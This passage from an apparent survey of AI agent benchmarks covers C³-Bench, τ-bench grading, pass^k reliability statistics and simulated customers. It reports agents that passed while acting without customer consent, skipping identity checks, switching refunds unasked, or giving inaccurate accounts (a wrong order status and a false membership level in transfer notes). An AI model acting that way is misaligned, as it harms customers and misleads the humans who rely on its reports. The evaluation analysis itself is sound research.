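| GPT-4o | 72.66 | 45.70 | 54.88 | 11.72 |
| GPT-5 | 62.11 | 39.06 | 49.12 | 5.86 |

Gemini's two C³-Bench scores cover different tasks, so the higher one isn't an improvement. The 61.04 percent score includes the first tasks, which have no hidden facts, while the 55.34 percent score averages only the second, third and fourth.

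Surprisingly, GPT-5 scored almost 6 points below GPT-4o, a much older model. Redundant calls made up 31.67 percent of GPT-5's errors, compared with 14.50 percent of GPT-4o's. Some of these calls may have been unnecessary and others sensible checks. The tree rejects both, so GPT-5's low score could reflect a different way of working as much as a lack of ability.

A few scores suggest technical problems. Llama 3.3 70B completed none of the 256 tasks that need several calls. DeepSeek-V3 completed 4.81 percent of the parallel tasks in the April 2025 version of the benchmark but 48.41 percent in the May version. The amount of history shown to the model seems unlikely to explain the jump, since it changed most other models' scores by only a few points. A different model release or call format is a more plausible explanation.

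Tencent also cites C³-Bench in *hunyuan a13b instruct*, the description published with one of its own models, as a test on which the model leads, alongside BFCL v3 and τ-bench. It reports a C³-Bench score of 63.5 percent for this model and 68.5 percent for its smaller Hunyuan-7B. Its figure for o1, 58.8 percent, matches o1's average over all tasks in WildToolBench, so the scores appear to be on the same scale. If they are, the 7-billion-parameter model would beat all 57 models in that paper.

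Hunyuan models may have an advantage on C³-Bench because other Hunyuan models drafted the requests and the reference calls. When several calls are reasonable, a model from the same family may be more likely to choose the reference call. Tencent could also have trained its models on similar data. Either would make the benchmark a poor way to compare Hunyuan with its competitors.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a study from outside Tencent, supports the broader finding that follow-up requests are harder. It tested nine models on conversations with one incomplete request and two follow-ups that depend on it. Every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. The best agent completed 69.6 percent of individual requests but only 39.8 percent of whole conversations. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and writes the follow-ups, so unlike in C³-Bench,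 the conversation isn't fixed in advance.

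## How does τ-bench grade a conversation by its end state?

Unlike in C³-Bench, the agent in τ-bench holds the whole conversation itself, with a simulated customer who replies to its messages. Runs of the same task can contain quite different messages and calls, so no single reference conversation would fit them all. The scorer therefore checks the final database and the facts the agent gave the customer after the conversation ends.

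### The shop, the airline and the customer

Yao and colleagues designed the functions and rules for an online shop and an airline by hand, and used GPT-4 to help generate the records.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Functions that write to the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other functions | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

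Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. The agent has to use functions to read it (to look up an order, for example) or write to it (to cancel one). Two other functions, a calculator and a transfer to a human colleague, do neither.

The agent also receives a written policy. In the shop, it must identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The airline's rules are more complex. For example, the number of free bags depends on the cabin and the customer's membership level.

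The functions enforce some of these rules, for instance by returning an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself. The airline's booking function, for example, accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The policy also allows only one call at a time, so a run that follows the rules doesn't include the parallel calls that BFCL and C³-Bench test.

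The simulated customer, which was GPT-4 in the original experiments, has instructions that the agent can't see. It sees the agent's messages but not its function calls. The customer starts the conversation, and ends it by writing a special marker. The agent can take up to 30 actions, counting both messages and function calls.

### Returning a water bottle

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has instructions to mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

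A good run might go like this:

1. The agent asks who she is and finds her account by name and postcode.
2. It looks up the order and sees that the bottle cost 54.04 dollars.
3. It looks up the pet beds and chairs in stock and works out that the exchange would save 41.64 dollars.
4. It explains that the shop allows either a return or an exchange, and gives her both amounts.
5. She chooses the return. The agent lists the details and asks her to confirm.
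6. After her "yes", it calls the return function.

The reference contains only the last call, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card. It also lists two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's messages. The score is

reward = database match × output check

Each factor is 0 or 1. The database match is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the reference call produces. The output check is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the listed text. Here is how some possible runs would fare:

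| What the agent does | Database match | Output check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the six steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up five unrelated products first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, then exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, then returns the bottle without waiting for her "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle, then gives her the two amounts the wrong way round | 1 | 1 | 1 |

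The last run passes because the output check looks for the text and not for what the agent says about it.

### Writing tasks with one correct outcome

Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct end state. Suppose the simulated customer's instructions didn't say where a refund should go. The customer might name a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the agent would fail one of the runs even if it handled both equally well.

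To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted the instructions, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on the task, then read the run and reworded anything ambiguous. They repeated this until they were satisfied that only one outcome was possible. They could then make the reference by copying and correcting the agent's calls. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those it rarely or never completed, since a task that always fails may have a faulty reference.

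The finished instructions include many fallback preferences. One customer wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a multicoloured backlight, but it is out of stock. The shop has two close alternatives, one with a white backlight and one with none. Either would be a sensible choice, so the instructions say he prefers the one without a backlight. An airline customer wants to use both of her travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and will pay the rest with a particular card.

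Once the outcome is fixed, the conversation can vary. The keyboard customer can refuse to give his email address and offer his name and postcode instead. The agent can look things up in any order. The exchange function sorts the item numbers before storing them, so the agent can list the items in any order too. BFCL's AST checker compares lists in order, so it could reject a call that lists the same items in a different order.

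However, the method doesn't test how well an agent helps customers choose, and real customers often haven't decided what they want. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that refining the tasks with one model's runs may have introduced some bias.

The outcome is also unique only among those the annotators foresaw. Cao and colleagues describe an airline customer with a family emergency who wants to cancel or change a ticket that allows neither. The reference outcome leaves the database unchanged. GPT-5 correctly refused both requests, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allows, and she accepted. That booking would have changed the database and failed the task. The run passed only because the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking.

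### The first results

In 2024, Yao and colleagues ran each task at least three times with 12 models. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, for six of the models.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 10.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8 | 14.4 |

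With only 50 airline tasks, the standard error of GPT-4o's airline score could be as high as 7 percentage points. Its half-point lead over Claude 3 Opus on those tasks is therefore too small to show which model is better, but its 17-point lead in retail is much more convincing.

Mixtral did poorly on retail tasks but nearly matched the leading models on airline tasks, possibly because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes such a task if the reference lists no required text.

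These scores are now out of date. Sierra later reported that the best models had passed 80 percent in retail. The highest score on Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is 56 percent, shared by o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Princeton has stopped adding models to the leaderboard, and its *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults.

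The code page for Sierra's *τ-bench* now directs users to its successor, τ²-bench. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench*, τ³-bench followed in March 2026. The original tasks are therefore of little use for judging the strongest models of late 2026.

### Where GPT-4o went wrong

Yao and colleagues examined one GPT-4o run of each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty runs failed. In four of these, the customer's instructions contained a typo or were ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them. The agent caused the other 36 failures.

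| Cause | Share of the 36 failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong argument in a call, or wrong or missing information for the customer | About 55% |
| Wrong decision about what to do | 25% |
| Only part of the request resolved | 19% |

These shares come from a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from about 40 to 70 percent.

In one run that failed because of a wrong argument, a simulated customer wanted to exchange her desk lamp for a less bright one. The agent offered her two lamps, one of which was exactly as bright as the one she had. She picked that one and confirmed the exchange. Yao and colleagues blame the agent for offering it, although a careful customer would have noticed that it was no dimmer. An agent can therefore get the customer's consent and still leave the database in the wrong state.

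GPT-4o made a **wrong decision** when the keyboard customer also wanted to exchange a thermostat from the same order. Under the policy, the agent must collect all the items first, because it can make only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the keyboard on its own, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The thermostat exchange then failed because the order no longer counted as delivered. GPT-4o didn't trace the failure to its own call, and transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that listed the order's status as "delivered".

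**Partial resolution.** Another customer had mistyped her address and wanted to correct it in her profile and on all her orders. She also wanted an easier jigsaw. GPT-4o looked at both of her orders, which had the same wrong address, but corrected only the one with the jigsaw. It made three of the four required changes and scored 0.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both did worse on retail tasks that needed more writes. As with C³-Bench's longer tasks, all-or-nothing scoring would produce some of this decline by itself, because each extra write is another chance to fail. But the scoring probably doesn't explain all of it, because Yao and colleagues also found runs in which the agent forgot something the customer had asked for at the start.

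### Taking the policy away

Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agents' input and reran the tasks to see how much the agents relied on it.

| Model and setting | With the policy (%) | Without the policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, retail | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, airline | 10.8 | 9.6 |

GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its airline successes, so it must have been using those rules at least some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost hardly any, which suggests that it couldn't apply the rules even when it had them. (The 33.2 percent differs from GPT-4o's 35.2 percent in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. The difference is tiny compared with the 22-point fall.)

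The small fall in retail is harder to interpret because removing the policy didn't remove all the rules. The agent still had the description of the exchange function, which says that the agent can exchange items only once per order and must ask for explicit confirmation. The function also rejects orders that haven't arrived. The airline policy, by contrast, says that the functions don't check whether a customer may change or cancel a flight. Yao and colleagues suggest another explanation for the retail result, which is that the shop's rules are close to common sense and the agents may have succeeded without making much use of the policy.

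The shop also has rules that barely affect the score, such as the one about asking the customer for a "yes". An agent without the policy could break them far more often and lose few points, so the 4.4-point fall doesn't show how well GPT-4o followed the shop's rules.

### What the end state shows about dependencies

A single write can depend on many earlier steps. In one airline task, a customer wants the cheapest economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with three bags. The reference contains one booking call, but its arguments come from several places:

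| Argument | Where the agent gets it |
|---|---|
| Two connecting flights in the evening | A flight search, after ruling out cheaper flights that leave too early |
| The passenger's date of birth | Her profile, because she prefers not to give it |
| No paid bags | Her gold membership, the cabin she chose and the policy's table of allowances |
| 250 dollars from a certificate and 5 from a card | The fare of 255 dollars and the limit of one certificate per booking |

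If the agent overlooks the user's membership or misreads a departure time, the mistake ends up in the reservation and the run fails. Unlike C³-Bench, τ-bench doesn't require annotators to list these dependencies.

The end state also exposes calls made in the wrong sequence, but only if the sequence changes the result. In the jigsaw task, the agent has to correct the order's address before it changes the jigsaw, because the shop doesn't allow further changes to an order after its items have changed. An agent that changed the jigsaw first would leave the wrong address in the database. But the database wouldn't show that an agent had read out a customer's order history before checking her identity.

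For the same reason, the final database usually doesn't show whether the agent got consent, but in one retail task it does. The lamp customer first asks to exchange both a water bottle and the lamp. Her instructions are to exchange only the lamp if the agent asks for confirmation. An agent that doesn't ask will exchange both and fail. More tasks like this would make the database a much better test of whether agents ask first, because the correct end state would depend on the customer's answer.

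The reward is 0 whether the agent chose the wrong flight or miscounted the bags, so a developer has to read the conversation to find out which dependency the agent got wrong. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) keeps τ-bench's comparison of states but separately checks that the calls respected their dependencies, accepting any valid order. It also records the first requirement that a failed run didn't meet.

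τ-bench compares databases only at the end, so an agent can also correct its mistakes. If it saves the wrong home address and fixes it three messages later, it can still pass. BFCL compares states after each turn and would fail a model that made the correction a turn late. τ-bench's approach seems fairer for an address, but some mistakes have consequences before anyone corrects them.

Failed calls don't count either. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 calls per retail task with a nonexistent identifier, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.08. These calls didn't change the database, so they lowered the agent's score only if it never found the right identifier.

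### Passes that break the rules

Yao and colleagues call a reward of 1 a necessary but perhaps not sufficient condition for success, since an agent can pass without getting the customer's consent. They accept this limitation because the score is fast to compute and needs no human or LLM judge. That was reasonable in 2024, since even the best models failed most airline tasks, but the limitation matters more now that agents pass more often.

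Cao and colleagues measured the problem using three newer models. They ran each task four times and had GPT-5 read every conversation. A pass counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, had actually done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

| Model | Retail passes (%) | Clean retail passes (%) | Airline passes (%) | Clean airline passes (%) |
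|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the passes, depending on the model and setting, therefore contained at least one undetected violation. Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking in retail under the original score but fell behind it when only passes without violations counted.

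The researchers read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with about 94 percent of the flags. They didn't do the same for the passes it had cleared, so it may have missed some violations. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations, which could have made it more lenient.

Some of these violations would seriously affect a customer. In one run, Kimi K2 Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. The customer had asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate, and when that failed, the model switched to a gift card without asking. The run passed because the reference used the same flight and gift card.

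In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a gold member in its note when transferring her to a human agent. The transfer function doesn't write to the database, so this error didn't affect the score, even though the human agent might have offered her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

Other violations are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed. Across all of the model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and making a call in the same message, which the policy forbids but most customers would never notice. The same study found seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check, which is far more serious. A count of violations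 is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it separates trivial violations from serious ones.

In other benchmarks too, agents can reach the right outcome while breaking procedural rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent.

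## What does pass^k say about reliability?

An agent that passes a τ-bench task once may fail it the next time, because the agent and the simulated customer can both word their messages differently. τ-bench (Yao et al.) therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks.

τ-Bench modelled pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials succeed, on pass@k, an older code-generation measure of the chance that at least one does. Pass@k suits programming because a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer can't choose the best of several attempts after an agent has wrongly cancelled their flight. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass^k falls or stays level, while pass@k rises or stays level.

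### Estimating it from a few trials

Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task. Any *k* of those trials are themselves *k* independent trials, so a tester can look at every possible group of *k* and count the groups that contain only successes. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

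The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

If six of eight trials succeed, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because every group of four contains at least one success.

A common shortcut, raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, overestimates pass^k on average. Here it gives (6/8)⁴ ≈ 0.32. Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives this shortcut as the formula for pass^k. The table shows the case where the agent's true chance of success is 75 percent, so the true pass^4 is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

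| Successes in 8 trials | Chance of this result | Estimate from groups of four | Estimate from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 31.1% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 20.8% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4 or fewer | 11.4% | 0.01 or less | 0.06 or less |
| **Average** | | **0.32** | **0.39** |

The shortcut is right for six successes only because six out of eight is the true rate, which the tester doesn't know. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the bias in two ways. Lucky results raise the fourth power by more than unlucky results lower it. The shortcut also amounts to drawing trials with replacement, so it can count the same success several times.

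The calculation is simplest when *k* equals *n*. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, runs every task five times and reports pass^5, which is the share of tasks that the agent solved all five times.

### The same average can hide different agents

Two agents can have the same ordinary success rate but very different pass^8 scores. An agent with a 60 percent chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 0.017, while one that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.60.

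| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent chance on every task | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o on retail tasks, 2024 paper | 0.61 | – | – | under 0.25 |
| GPT-4o on retail tasks, τ-bench code page | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.38 | – |
| Always solves the same 60 percent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o falls between the two extremes. If it had the same 61 percent chance of solving every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 0.02, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. But a task that an agent always solves counts fully toward pass^8, so GPT-4o can't have always solved more than a quarter of the tasks. At least 36 of its 61 percentage points therefore came from tasks it sometimes failed.

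The code page's figures also show how much the tasks differed. Pass^2 is the average of the squared success chances, so subtracting the square of the average chance leaves their variance:

0.491 − 0.604² ≈ 0.126

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 36 percentage points. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating such a large gap as a warning that the trials may not be independent. But when results are averaged over a whole benchmark, differences between tasks are enough to produce the gap, even if each task's trials are independent.

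Each trial starts afresh, so an agent doesn't get worse as it repeats a task, although Sierra's description of strong models as ones that "degrade over multiple attempts" could suggest that it does. After GPT-4o had succeeded once on a task, its chance of succeeding again was 0.491/0.604, or 81 percent. After three successes, the chance of a fourth was 89 percent. The pass^k curve flattens because the tasks that the agent has passed every time are increasingly the ones it is good at.

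One could object that each of a shop's customers contacts the agent once, not eight times with the same request, so the number who leave without help depends on the single-attempt success rate. Milletarì and Kundu accordingly call this rate a central measure of practical performance. If real requests resembled the tasks, the two imaginary agents would fail the same number of customers.

pass^k also shows how predictable those failures are. A shop could give the second agent the 60 percent of requests that it always handles and send the rest to people, if staff could tell the two kinds apart in advance. Dividing the requests would not help with the first agent, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

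### How many tasks and trials are enough?

Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. An agent's results vary between trials of the same task, and a different selection of tasks would have been easier or harder. For *M* tasks with *n* trials each, the standard error is

√[ (*V* + *W* ÷ *n*) ÷ *M* ]

Each task has a true chance of success, *p*. *V* is the variance of *p* between tasks. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, and it measures the noise in a single trial.

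On the 50 airline tasks, the code page gives GPT-4o 0.420 for pass^1 and 0.273 for pass^2. That makes *V* about 0.097 and *W* about 0.147, which leads to these standard errors:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 |

With four trials per task, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's 42 percent would run from about 32 to 52 percent. The code page lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46 percent, well inside that range. Extra trials per task soon stop narrowing the interval, and a tester who can run 200 conversations learns more about the average by trying 200 tasks once than by trying 50 tasks four times. But pass^k for any *k* above 1 can't be measured with a single trial per task, so testers who want to measure consistency have to repeat tasks and cover fewer of them.

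Testers sometimes treat repeated trials of the same task as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and an average success rate of 48 percent. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 trials as unrelated gave 2.5.

These calculations apply to a claim about similar tasks that the agent hasn't seen. For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, only the variation between trials matters. *BC-Bench* gives an interval that covers only this variation, on a fixed set of tasks. Either kind of interval can be useful, but readers need to know which one a paper gives.

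Pass^k is often less certain than the average. If *k* and *n* are both 4, each task contributes either 0 or 1. A pass^4 of 20 percent on the airline tasks would mean that the agent solved 10 of the 50 tasks in all four trials, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 33 percent. A perfect record on a single task can also mislead, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of solving the task has a 73 percent chance of solving it three times in a row. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

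Comparing two agents can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both attempt the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one set-up solves every time and the other doesn't. The paper also compares the number of successes on each task, which can reveal an improvement from one success to two that pass^k would miss.

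Cost limits the number of trials. Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents for the GPT-4o agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer each time they ran a retail task, so eight trials of all 115 tasks would have cost about $560.

### Repeated trials of newer models

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests in-car assistants that have 58 functions to call and 19 rules to follow. It has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that are impossible because a function or some information is missing, and 50 with an ambiguous request. The agent must say that it can't do the impossible tasks. For the ambiguous ones, it should look for the answer in the data it has before asking the driver. Each model tried each task three times. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

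| Model | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: at least one of three | Ordinary: all three | Ambiguous: average | Ambiguous: at least one of three | Ambiguous: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 93 | 80 | 58 | 68 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 88 | 66 | 46 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 85 | 61 | 56 | 70 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 69 | 57 | 34 | 46 | 22 |

GPT-5 solved 68 percent of the 50 ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36 percent every time, so its result changed between trials on 16 tasks. About 90 percent of its failures on ambiguous tasks came from acting or asking before it had gathered the available information. On ordinary tasks, it evidently could follow the rule to check the weather before opening the sunroof, but it did so only some of the time.

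GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4.1 by 10 points on average in the ordinary tasks, but by only 4 points when all three trials had to succeed. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.2's word choices were more random. Kirmayr and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 where they could, but OpenAI fixes it at 1 for its GPT-5 reasoning models.

Pass^k is also sensitive to mistakes the agent didn't make, because all k trials must succeed. Kirmayr and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in only 2.4 percent of GPT-5's runs on ordinary tasks, but these errors alone lowered its pass^5 by 6 points.

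The models in CAR-bench are no longer the strongest. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Thinkingbox-Bench, which has 507 customer-service and office-support tasks. They ran each task 20 times and scored the final state of the records, as τ-bench does.

| Model | Average success (%) | All 20 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
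| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5's lead over Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grows from 9 points to 30. The published standard errors suggest this is because Opus 5's success rates vary more between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 43 points compared with 35 for Kimi-K3, so more of them are near 0 or 100 percent. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but solved few of them reliably.

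Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further by rewarding successful runs on other tasks, which raised its average to 60.8 percent. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but the trained model's pass^5 and pass^20 were higher. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

Progress in consistency has been slower elsewhere. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers τ-bench and GAIA, a test of open-ended research tasks. It reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but that reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench and, for these two models, not at all on GAIA. Its reliability score combines several measures. The one closest to pass^k is

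consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in four trials out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, since it always gets the same result, whereas its pass^k would be 0. This helps explain why Princeton can find that small models are often as consistent as large ones, and it means that a consistency score needs an accuracy score beside it.

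### What the repeats leave unchanged

In τ-bench, every trial of a task has the same customer instructions, policy and starting database, so trials can differ only in what the models generate. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so most of the variation probably began with the customer. Li and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 1 and the user's to 0.3, and kept the opening message the same. pass^8 scores from different benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable, even if the tasks are equally hard.

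pass^k measures an agent's consistency when the same situation recurs, but not its robustness, which is how well it copes when the situation changes. If the booking system never fails during the test, for example, the results don't include how the agent would respond to a failed search. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore uses pass^k for only one of its three dimensions of reliability.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robustness by adding disturbances to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some make the user's messages ambiguous, contradictory or rambling. Others make functions fail or return incomplete, wrong or misleading data. The tasks are meant to remain solvable. The table gives average success rates over four trials, in percent, for models in their reasoning modes.

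| Model | No disturbance | Disturbed user messages | Disturbed function results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |

Qwen3-Max scored 17 points above o3 in undisturbed runs but one point below it when the function results were unreliable. Repeating the undisturbed runs, however many times, would not have shown this reversal.

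The size of these drops is a poor guide to performance in a real shop. Wang and colleagues tuned the disturbances to do as much damage as possible to a strong model, and ordinary customers and server faults aren't tuned that way. They also describe a stricter success rule that rejects a correct outcome if the agent took a wrong step along the way. If they applied it only to the disturbed runs, part of each drop would come from the stricter scoring.

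Princeton's results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues on which changes matter most. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that most agents handle technical faults well but that some are sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Wang and colleagues found unreliable functions more harmful than unclear users. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different faults, since a plausible wrong answer from a function is harder to notice than an error. But Wang and colleagues also found outright failures especially damaging, so this can't fully explain the difference.

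AgentNoiseBench reports averages rather than pass^k, so it doesn't show whether an agent that copes with a disturbance once would do so again. A tester could find out by running each disturbed task several times and computing pass^k.

BFCL v3, ComplexFuncBench and C³-Bench don't report pass^k or pass@k by default, although their pass-or-fail grading would allow it. Their user messages are fixed in advance, so repeated runs would differ only in the agent's choices, and scores would probably vary less than τ-bench's. Results would still vary somewhat, as they did when xLAM-2-32B attempted C³-Bench's opening tasks twice.

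## How much does the score depend on the simulated customer?

When a tester repeats a τ-bench task, the same language model plays the customer each time. Replacing that model can change the score a great deal. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent on the same 375 tasks with seven different models as the customer. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, depending on which model played the customer.

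### What a simulated customer can get wrong

The customer model can depart from its private instructions in several ways, some helpful to the agent and some harmful. In this table, the first and last examples come from Jain and Sandhu's runs, and the lamp example comes from τ-bench. The other two are hypothetical.

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing too much | A customer opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." | The agent has less to find out |
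| Forgetting an instruction | Mei Davis doesn't ask how much each option would save | The agent may leave out an amount that the scorer looks for |
| Agreeing to a bad proposal | A customer who wants a dimmer lamp accepts one that is just as bright | The wrong item ends up in the database |
| Ending early | A customer leaves after the first of two requests | The database lacks a required change |
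| Inventing a fact | A customer reports that a picture message went through, though the last check had failed | The agent may stop looking for the fault |

Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also have limited knowledge and skill, and that agents should be able to handle them. That's a fair response to the lamp example, since a careful agent wouldn't have offered the lamp. The argument is less fair when the customer departs from the instructions, because the reference end state assumes that the customer followed them, so an agent can fail even if it does exactly what the customer asks.

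### How τ-bench tested its own customer

Yao and colleagues tried four ways of running the customer model, with GPT-4o as the agent on the airline tasks. The plain method prompts the model for its next message. In the second, the model writes out its reasoning first. In the third, a checker rejects messages until one is acceptable. In the fourth, the model revises each message until the checker accepts it. For each method, they read 50 failed runs and decided what was at fault.

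| Method | Agent's success (%) | Failures blamed on the customer (%) | Failures with another cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning first | 30.0 | 2 | 10 |
| Check and retry | 39.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Check and revise | 40.6 | 4 | 4 |

The customer therefore seemed to cause very few failures, though the 4 percent figure represents only two of 50 runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval is about 1 to 13 percent. The researchers also read only failed runs, so they couldn't have found cases where the customer made a task too easy.

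The paper describes the four methods as similar. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 4 points, judging by how much GPT-4o's airline results vary between trials. The 4-point gain from revising messages could easily be chance, but the gap of almost 11 points between the best and worst methods is harder to explain by chance.

### A customer with a phone

τ-bench's customers can only talk. In technical support, the customer also has to do things, such as restart a phone, that the agent can't do for them. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom company to the shop and the airline to test this.

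The agent has 13 functions for the company's records, and the customer has 30 for a simulated phone. Suppose a traveller has no mobile data abroad. The agent can see that roaming is off for the line and turn it on, but only the customer can see that the phone is in airplane mode and turn airplane mode off. The agent has to ask the right question, explain what to do, and find out whether it worked.

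Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Two players share one state, made up of the company's records, the phone and the conversation so far. Each player sees only part of the state and has their own actions, and only one acts at a time.

The phone also reduces how much the customer has to invent. In τ-bench, the customer model has to make up anything its instructions don't cover, but in the telecom tasks it can check the status bar and report what is there. Barres and colleagues kept the customer's functions simple and had the customer act only in response to the agent, so that solving the problem remained the agent's job.

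**Building tasks from parts.** Each telecom task combines several small faults, and each fault has three kinds of function:

- A setup function creates the fault, for example by switching airplane mode on.
- A solution function fixes it, for example by switching airplane mode off.
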